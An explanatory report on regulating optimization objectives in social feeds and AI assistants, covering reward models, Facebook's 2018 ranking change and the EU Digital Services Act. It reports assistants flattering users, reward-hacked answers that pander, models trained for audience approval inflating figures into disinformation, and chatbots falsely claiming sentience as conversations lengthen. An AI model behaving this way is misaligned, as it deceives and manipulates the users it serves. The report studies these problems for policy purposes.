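# Regulating what recommender systems and AI assistants are optimized for

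## What an optimization objective is and where a rule can reach it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos on YouTube's home page. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers requests in conversation. Companies build both by optimization. Engineers choose a measurable quantity, called the optimization objective, and software adjusts the system to make that quantity as large as possible. Nobody can directly measure whether an evening of videos did someone good, so engineers usually use a proxy metric, a countable substitute for the goal such as clicks or minutes watched.

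Consumer law has mostly dealt with particular methods of influence, such as a fake countdown on a shopping page. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China now also write rules about what a system is optimized for. They worry that a system tuned to increase time spent or return visits can learn to manipulate people in ways that aren't on any list of forbidden methods.

### Ranking a feed

When someone opens an app, a fast program first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model then predicts how this person would react to each one, working mostly from records of how similar people reacted to similar posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. The last step is arithmetic. The service multiplies the probability of each reaction by a number, its ranking weight, and adds up the results:

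$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{reaction}_i)$$

Posts then appear roughly in order of score. X (2026) uses this sum for its "For You" feed. Its model predicts fifteen reactions, among them likes, replies, reposts and lingering on a post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. X published the code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), so outsiders can read the formula.

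Suppose a service has to rank two videos for a person. For each video, it predicts the chance that the person will watch to the end and the chance that they will call it worthwhile if asked later.

| | Watched to the end | Called worthwhile later | Score, watching only | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Video B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

A service that counts only watching puts A first. With a weight of one half on each prediction, A scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and B scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, so B goes first. If the two weights must add up to one, B goes first whenever the weight on watching is below two thirds. Only the weights change between these cases, and people set them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems (2022)* stresses that teams inside companies choose and evaluate the objectives, as Facebook's did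 when it changed its ranking objective in 2018.

In practice the second prediction is much harder to make, because every view leaves a record of watching, while a judgement of worth needs a survey that few users see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used predicted survey answers, but one platform put the typical correlation between its predictions and people's real answers at only about 0.2. Reactions are plentiful and easier to predict, but they are only partial evidence of value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people can reply because they are angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

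### Training an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The pre-trained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pre-trained Llama model that received an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Developers next fine-tune the model on well-written answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format.

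Human preferences come in after that. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, $r$. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two answers' numbers yields the chance that a person prefers the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

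A one-point lead in the reward model's score corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For mathematics and code, developers now also use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the result is correct. No such check exists for warmth or readiness to agree, so the preference score still matters most for those traits.

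Companies usually combine several signals when training an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and identifies their relative weighting as one influence on the finished model. These weights serve the same purpose as a feed's ranking weights, but are harder for an inspector to find in the finished product. A feed's software applies its weights whenever someone opens the app, so they remain in the running code. An assistant's reward weights are used during training, which produces a model made up of billions of unlabelled numbers.

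Before a release, OpenAI runs prepared tests, has experts talk to the model, and then runs a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These results can be the deciding factor in a release, as they were for an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

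The reward model's score is itself a proxy. Lambert describes how, when training optimizes for it too heavily, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as judged by people or separate tests, peaks and then declines. The model writes longer, more confident answers that score well but help no more than before, or it panders to the user. Engineers can slow this by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting version, but Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model of preferences.

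### Four meanings of "the objective"

People in policy debates use the word "objective" for at least four things, and a rule that covers one may not cover the others.

| Meaning | In a feed | In an assistant | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term in the formula | Ranking weights | Reward signals and their weights | Code and training records |
| The metric that decides which version ships | Change in clicks or daily users during a test | User ratings, usage patterns | Records of tests and launch decisions |
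| The firm's business goal | Advertising revenue | Subscriptions, growth in use | Plans, accounts, staff targets |
| What the finished system in fact pursues | Regularities in what it shows | Habits in how it answers | Tests on the running system |

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy for feeds, from the ranking formula, through launch tests of one or two weeks and team goals measured over six to twelve months, up to company-wide targets. These levels can conflict. For example, a firm could remove watch time from its ranking formula but still launch only the versions that raise watch time. After enough rounds of selection, the feed would again be optimized for watch time, even though the published formula would still be accurate.

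The last row of the table is the hardest to pin down because it concerns what training produced, regardless of what anyone wrote into the formula. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. A third model played an audience of twenty personas, and training reinforced the posts that this audience preferred. Both writing models were instructed to stay truthful. Under one training method, Qwen's posts came to win about 57.5 percent of contests against those of its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The trained models sometimes inflated the number of deaths an article had reported. Llama's posts also won more often after the same training, yet its share of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The audience was simulated and the models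 were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial product. Still, the two models had the same objective and the same instructions, and a regulator who read both could not have predicted which model's share of disinformation would rise.

### Engagement and retention

Engagement is how much people use a service within a period, measured in clicks, replies, messages or minutes. Retention is whether they come back or keep paying, measured, for example, by the share still active after seven days. The two often rise together. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does.

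Short-term engagement and long-term retention can diverge because a person may react strongly today to something that makes the service less worth opening next month. Facebook once switched off several quality terms in its ranking, including the one that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse in 2012, when it stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to combine clicks with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. A company that judges a new version on a two-week test can therefore choose one that later drives users away.

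Firms have a commercial reason to correct that mistake, and some of the corrections improve the feed. But retention is also a proxy. It rises whether people return because a service helps them or because they find it hard to leave.

### Rules about techniques and rules about objectives

A technique rule forbids a particular method of influence. Much of the law on dark patterns, interface designs that deceive or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, works this way. So does Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a breach also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it. Aiming for engagement is not in itself a breach. The European Commission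 considers a companion AI designed to increase user engagement unlikely to cause significant harm if it uses no manipulative or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Technique rules have the advantage that an inspector can often check compliance just by using the product. They work less well where nobody chose the technique. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, platforms employ psychologists to design interfaces, but the ranking algorithm mostly finds patterns in behaviour, and engineers give it little human insight about what hooks people.

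A rule that bans specific conversational techniques can leave an assistant other ways to prolong conversations. *EUDAIMONIA (2026)*, a set of tests for assistants, lists "engagement hooks" that a legislator could readily turn into such a rule: cliffhangers, guilt over the user's absence, assurances of being always available, excitement at the user's presence, and unrequested warmth. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* reports that heavy users' conversations went on more than 50 percent longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Messages that ascribed grand significance also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may prompt the chatbot to produce such messages. But if the messages do keep people talking, an assistant trained for long conversations could learn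 to produce them without using cliffhangers or guilt. Even if the legislator added false claims of sentience to the list, training on the same measure could lead the assistant to use another technique that the list omits.

An objective rule requires a firm to disclose what its system is optimized for, or limits what the system may be optimized for. Under the mildest form, the firm must publish its main ranking criteria or give them to a regulator. This covers the ranking formula, but it covers the metrics used to decide which changes to launch only if the law names them.

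A rule requiring user choice goes a little further. The firm must offer, say, a feed that does not depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. The default feed keeps its objective, and users tend to stay with defaults. On most of the platforms at the workshop, at most a few percent of users used the ranking controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document showing that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when hiding them was the default.

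A duty to assess and reduce risk requires a firm to examine the effects of its own design and act on the findings. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act impose such a duty on the largest online platforms. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that three rounds of assessments have largely avoided engagement-based ranking and focused on "bad actors" who post harmful material. They want the last and strongest form of rule, a ban on a goal. Their proposal would outlaw design that structurally subjects users to the provider's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy, and would add a blacklist of specific practices. Combining the two is sensible because a blacklist is easy to enforce and the general ban covers practices the drafters did not foresee. However, courts would find the general ban harder to apply, because almost every commercial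 design serves the provider's interests to some degree.

### Purpose tests and effect tests

A ban can test for purpose, meaning whether the firm aimed at the forbidden result, or for effect, meaning whether its system produces that result, whatever the firm intended. This choice is separate from whether the rule targets techniques or objectives. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act targets techniques and accepts proof of either purpose or effect: the technique must have "the objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour. "Objective" there means the aim of the practice, which need not match any term in a training formula. Negotiators added the words about effect to the Commission's first draft, and the ban now applies even without an intention to manipulate. Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the same reasoning applies to chatbots, so a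 provider must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

Under a purpose test, the regulator examines internal documents, staff targets and records of launch decisions. The test is weak when a firm sincerely aims at "satisfaction" but measures it by return visits. It is weaker still when the harmful behaviour emerged in training, because a developer in El and Zou's position could show the regulator written instructions telling the model to be truthful.

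An effect test avoids the inquiry into motives, but effects are hard to measure. In platform experiments, ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which only very large samples can detect. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such small effects don't prove the changes are harmless, partly because an average change of 1 percent may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users. A regulator who looks only at averages would miss that group, and the company usually holds the data that would reveal it. For this reason, Albert and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its design does not exploit users.

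Every rule about objectives therefore faces two questions. The first is whether a regulator can see what a firm optimized a system for, when the firm holds the ranking code, reward weights and launch records. The second is whether the rule holds when engagement brings in the revenue. Companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because, according to a separate Knight First Amendment Institute essay, these metrics "represent the user attention they can sell to advertisers." If a new rule reduces the time users spend on a product, the firm has a standing reason to win that time back through whichever of the four objectives the rule did not cover.

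## Facebook's 2018 change of ranking objective

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the main scroll of posts in the app. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Internal documents leaked in 2021, so outsiders can follow in some detail what happened when the company replaced one proxy metric with another.

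### Reasons for the change

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how the new ranking would work. Facebook would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. It would prioritize posts from friends and family over public content, so publishers and businesses could expect to reach fewer people, especially if their posts drew few comments. Mosseri also promised that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had foreseen at least one way to game the new measure.

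Zuckerberg justified the change with research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents, describes a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One employee combined the two reasons in a training video, saying that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

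Zuckerberg warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. Facebook (2018) told investors that it had already fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day because of changes made in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, or some 5 percent of their time according to the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*. Those hours were lost before the January change, so they don't measure its effect. Fourth-quarter revenue might have grown faster without the cut, but it was still 47 percent higher than a year earlier.

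### Points for likes, comments and reshares

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like was worth 1. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without text. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether friends, group members or strangers were interacting. Here is how two invented posts would score without the multipliers:

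| | Points each | Post A, a family photo | Post B, a disputed news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes = 100 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 reactions = 50 | 20 reactions = 100 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none = 0 | 4 reshares = 20 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments = 60 | 15 comments = 450 |
| Total | | 112 interactions, 210 points | 59 interactions, 590 points |

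Post B gets about half as many interactions as Post A but almost three times as many points. Three quarters of its score comes from comments, and a comment adds 30 points whether its author is congratulating or insulting someone.

The two main newspaper accounts differ on what the points were for. Hagey and Horwitz describe them as a way to measure the success of the change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), describes similar values as weights in the ranking formula, with five points for an emoji reaction and up to 30 for a reply. If both accounts are right, Facebook was checking its formula against the same values it had built into it. A quarrel with many comments would rank high and then count as evidence that the ranking worked.

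Outsiders could not have noticed this at the time, because Facebook did not publish its weights. In 2017, when a reaction already counted five times as much as a like, the company told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes."

The angry reaction became the best-known part of the change, which may be misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the Washington Post's headline because Facebook gave the higher weight to all the new reactions, not just "angry". According to a 2020 document, people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry" (11 billion times a week against 429 million). Comments probably mattered more than angry reactions. Post B, for example, would still have 490 points if all twenty of its reactions were angry and Facebook counted them as zero.

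### Effects on what people posted

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favored divisive material. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in getting the ranking changed.

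Facebook's own data scientists nevertheless agreed with much of the complaint. Hagey and Horwitz quote the scientists' finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 two company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. They also reported that parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties may prefer to blame the algorithm for their choice of tone. Still, the explanation is consistent with the point system, since attacks draw comments and comments earned points.

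The change also had benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which 0.5 percent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking than in a comparison group without it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

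These results can all be true. An A/B test measures the effect of changing the ranking while the supply of posts stays the same. But if a Polish party posts more negative content to suit the new ranking, its followers in both the test and comparison groups get those posts, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

### Fixes proposed, adopted and refused

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality, proposed several corrections. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. The team later concentrated on "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a term that ranked a post higher if Facebook's software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing the term for civic and health posts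 cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The team then asked to extend the change. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would therefore leave in place a harm that the new metric, MSI, had helped to cause if fixing the harm materially lowered MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

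In 2018 Facebook cut the ranking weight of all reactions, including "angry", from five points to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic posts and health misinformation, and staff proposed giving reactions different weights. Managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. The recorded reason was reluctance to treat one emotion differently from another. Staff had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protest movements. In 2020, after research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook did not change, according to one of the documents that Merrill and Oremus read.

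Demoting individual harmful posts was not a reliable substitute for changing the weights. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook halved the scores of posts it judged to be bad, but a post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, disputes the conclusions that critics draw from this history. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), by the company's then head of global affairs, accuses the newspaper of selective quotation and "deliberate mischaracterizations". Clegg also argues that some of the changes researchers propose would do more harm than the problem they address. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg asked whether a company that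 put profit above people would have made a change that it knew would reduce time on the site. He called the idea that the company pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical."

Clegg's general point is reasonable, since a company can't adopt every proposal and leaked memos are a partial record. Zuckerberg is also right that people spent less time on Facebook. But in tests in August 2018, the new ranking also brought gains the company valued, slowing the decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. The more damaging evidence, even if no one wanted users to be angry, is that staff described a side effect and Zuckerberg made correcting it conditional on engagement.

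### Ranking by what people say they want

Facebook had switched from optimizing for one behavior, watching, to optimizing for another, interacting. An alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this idea on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

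The results below compare the engagement feed with the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed against chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
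| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the service, so time spent was a poor measure of what users said they wanted, at least for politics.

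The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They counted a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, and showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. However, almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Following people's stated wishes could therefore show them fewer tweets from opponents but just as many attacks on those opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

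This third feed was only a calculation, and nobody scrolled through it for a month, so the experiment can't show whether it would have kept users. The feed also used people's real answers, while a platform would have to predict most of them, and those predictions are often weak. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, helps explain why interaction is an unreliable proxy. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended to conflict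 with them slightly (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies did not, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, probably because people reply to posts they object to. Yet X's published 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, close to Facebook's 30 points for a significant comment. Both companies thus gave the most weight to responses that people write to opponents as well as friends. The researchers suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them, but they did not test this causally, and their engagement data covered only 149 people.

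### Whether a better objective costs money

Evidence from inside the platforms is mixed on whether better ranking loses users, so firms might sometimes adopt it without being compelled to. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants generally believed many quality measures raise long-term retention, even where the posts that score well on quality draw less engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had passed that of a comparison group by three months. Facebook's two-year test without several quality terms showed the same pattern in reverse.

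Survey answers looked promising as a ranking signal. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms told a workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models were not. In 2024 the workshop's organizers knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

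Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Viewers rate on a five-point scale how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), found that another survey measure was better than engagement signals at predicting whether people came back the next day. When a social media platform added it to the last stage of ranking for a 14-day trial, engagement, retention and content quality all improved. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, moved hostile political posts down on Twitter and found no drop in liking or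 sharing.

So a better objective does not always cost money. But these cases are skewed toward successes, because companies have little reason to publish trials in which a better objective lost users. Fourteen days is also much too short to determine the effect on long-term retention, as YouTube's three months and Facebook's two years show.

Firms may be slow to make a ranking change even when they would lose almost nothing by it. Facebook staff raised doubts about the reaction weights early on, yet the "angry" reaction counted in the ranking for about three years before the company removed it, with no measured loss of activity. Regulators could shorten such delays by requiring firms to test these changes and explain any refusal to make them. Other changes reduce engagement even in the long run, and regulators cannot rely on firms' self-interest to bring those about.

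### Regulating a proxy that a firm can replace

Facebook's new formula would have complied with a 2018 law against ranking posts by time spent, and time spent did fall. A test of the company's purpose would also have been hard to apply, because an inspector would have found both sincere statements about well-being and memos about declining comments. The harm came through the replacement metric, and much of it arose outside the company as publishers and political parties learned what the ranking rewarded.

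If Facebook had published the weights, anyone could have worked out that fifteen comments outweigh four hundred likes and corrected the company's statement to Mashable. But the weights alone would not have shown that a Polish party was about to change its tone. Facebook learned this months after the launch, by talking to parties and examining which posts spread. A rule about objectives would need to require such checks after every major change of metric, including checks on what people have begun to post, and give the regulator access to the proposed fixes that managers rejected.

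If firms were required to rank by surveys, the results would still depend on which question they asked. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that answers differ greatly between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and that a platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous one that supports a decision it already favors. Meta's Reels survey asks about interests, and a person can be very interested in videos they later regret watching.

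The 2018 goal also did not extend to everything Facebook built afterwards. Competing with TikTok became a top priority for Meta, and with Reels, the app again centered on the kind of video that Zuckerberg had wanted people to watch less of. Engadget's *Facebook is using AI to supercharge the algorithm that recommends you videos* reports that an executive described a new recommendation system for Reels to investors and cited an 8 to 10 percent rise in watch time as evidence that it worked.

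## The Digital Services Act's disclosure duty and its feed without profiling

In 2018 outsiders could not find out how many points Facebook gave a comment, and no EU rule made Facebook offer its users a different ranking. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, now requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems choose what people see (Article 27) and requires the largest platforms to offer a version that does not use profiling (Article 38). Many of the largest platforms' duties under the DSA began on 25 August 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*.

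### The wording of Article 27

Article 27 covers online platforms in general, not just the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023), although a separate provision exempts small firms. Its first paragraph requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. According to the text in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, the main parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user. The term is therefore closer in meaning to "reasons" than to what engineers call parameters, which are the numbers inside a model, of which there may be billions.

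The second paragraph requires the platform to give, at a minimum, the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what it suggests and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. The platform decides, at least initially, which criteria are significant enough to mention. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that the platform need not give information on every parameter.

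The paragraph also does not require numbers. A platform could write that comments count for more than likes because they show that a post has started a conversation. That sentence would give a reason for their relative importance without revealing whether a comment counts twice as much as a like or thirty times as much.

The difference matters because the size of a weight can reverse a ranking. Take again video A, which scored 0.6 for watching to the end and 0.3 for worth, and video B, which scored 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose the service discloses both criteria and explains that watching counts for more because it is easier to predict:

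| Weight on watching | Weight on worth | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |

The disclosure is accurate in both rows. A user who read it could not tell which video the service would put on top.

Article 27 also does not require a platform to name its optimization objective. It requires platforms to disclose their criteria for choosing items, so it partly covers the ranking formula. It does not mention the metrics a company uses to decide which version of a feed to launch, the targets of the teams that build the feed, or the behaviors the system learned in training.

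The third paragraph requires a platform with several options for ordering information to let users select one and change it at any time. Reviglio and Fabbri note in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* that the switch must be accessible, and the law requires it to be "directly and easily accessible" from the same section of the service where the ordering happens. The paragraph governs how a platform presents existing options but does not require it to create a second one.

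Regulators can look beyond a company's terms and conditions. Freshfields lists an annual audit by an outside firm and data access for regulators and approved researchers among the Act's requirements, and the Commission can also inspect a company. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that this "vertical" transparency, towards oversight bodies, matters most for understanding the combined risks of recommender systems. That seems right for information about what a system is optimized for, since few users would study a table of weights. But Article 27 sets a duty to explain criteria, and a company can pass an audit of that duty without the auditor asking which results count as success in its launch tests.

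### What the platforms publish

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, is a detailed example. It describes how a small model picks about 700 posts from accounts the user follows, and larger models then make predictions about them. The system then gives about 500 posts a "relevance score" and ranks them. Meta says the purpose is to show people what they will find "most valuable and relevant".

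The list of predictions is more informative than that phrase. It includes how long a person is likely to spend on a post and on its author's profile, whether they will look at the first post for more than ten seconds, and how likely that post is to keep them "spending time in your Feed during this session". Meta therefore discloses on its own website that Instagram predicts whether a post will prolong a visit, but readers can't tell how much that prediction affects the order of the feed, because Meta gives neither the formula nor the weights. Meta also notes that the models and their inputs change frequently, but it gives no record of the changes.

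One item on the list is how likely someone is to "enjoy" a post. The signals used to predict this include whether the person likes, comments on or reshares the post, and how long they look at it, so the prediction is based largely on engagement. Meta's *Ranking and content*, a more general account, also mentions surveys on whether a post was "worth your time", again without giving their weight.

TikTok and YouTube published similar accounts before the DSA existed. In *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020), TikTok explained that watching a longer video to the end is a strong sign of interest, while being in the same country as its creator is a weak one. YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021) lists clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. Both accounts describe the kinds of evidence used in ranking, but not in enough detail for a reader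 to recalculate a ranking.

X has gone further than Article 27 requires by publishing code. The 2023 release, when the company was still called Twitter, included a set of ranking weights but not the training data or the trained models. The January 2026 release contains the formula without the numerical weights, so a reader cannot tell how many predicted likes would offset a predicted block.

A regulator with the complete code would still have much to learn about what the algorithm favors. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X in the summer of 2023, a few months after the first release of its code. They still had to collect feeds, so they paid participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each of X's two feed settings. At the start of the study 784 people did so, and 599 did at the end. The algorithm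 promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. A regulator who had read only the weights would have missed both effects, because a formula made up of likes, replies and reposts has no term for conservative content or traditional media.

### A fuller disclosure

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, proposed a much broader duty. Platforms would publish the input data and weights in their recommender systems, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the product teams responsible. They would also run long-term experiments that withhold the latest feed changes from some users, and publish the combined results.

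Set against the four meanings of "objective", the proposal covers much that Article 27 omits:

| Meaning of "objective" | Article 27 | X's January 2026 code | *Better Feeds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the formula | Main criteria, in words | Formula without the weights | Input data and weights |
| Metric that decides which version ships | Not covered | Not included | Partly, through metrics of long-term value |
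| The firm's business goal | Not covered | Not included | Partly, through the metrics for product teams |
| What the finished system pursues | Not covered | Not included | Partly, through long-term experiments |

The team metrics are perhaps the most useful addition. Weights can change from week to week, and a regulator would need a dated log to follow them. A product team's targets change more slowly and influence which weights it tries. If Facebook had disclosed in 2020 that it judged changes by their effect on "meaningful social interactions", outsiders could have guessed why a misinformation fix that lowered this metric would be hard to get approved.

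The usual objection to publishing weights is that spammers and publishers would exploit them. The objection has some merit, because BuzzFeed could have learned from a precise list of points exactly how much Facebook's ranking rewarded a quarrel. But BuzzFeed and political parties in Poland and Spain learned what the ranking rewarded without a list, by watching how their posts performed. Secrecy kept this information from the public more effectively than from the people with most reason to exploit it. A company could also give sensitive weights to the regulator alone and publish the team metrics and experimental results, which would help spammers much less.

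### What Article 38 requires

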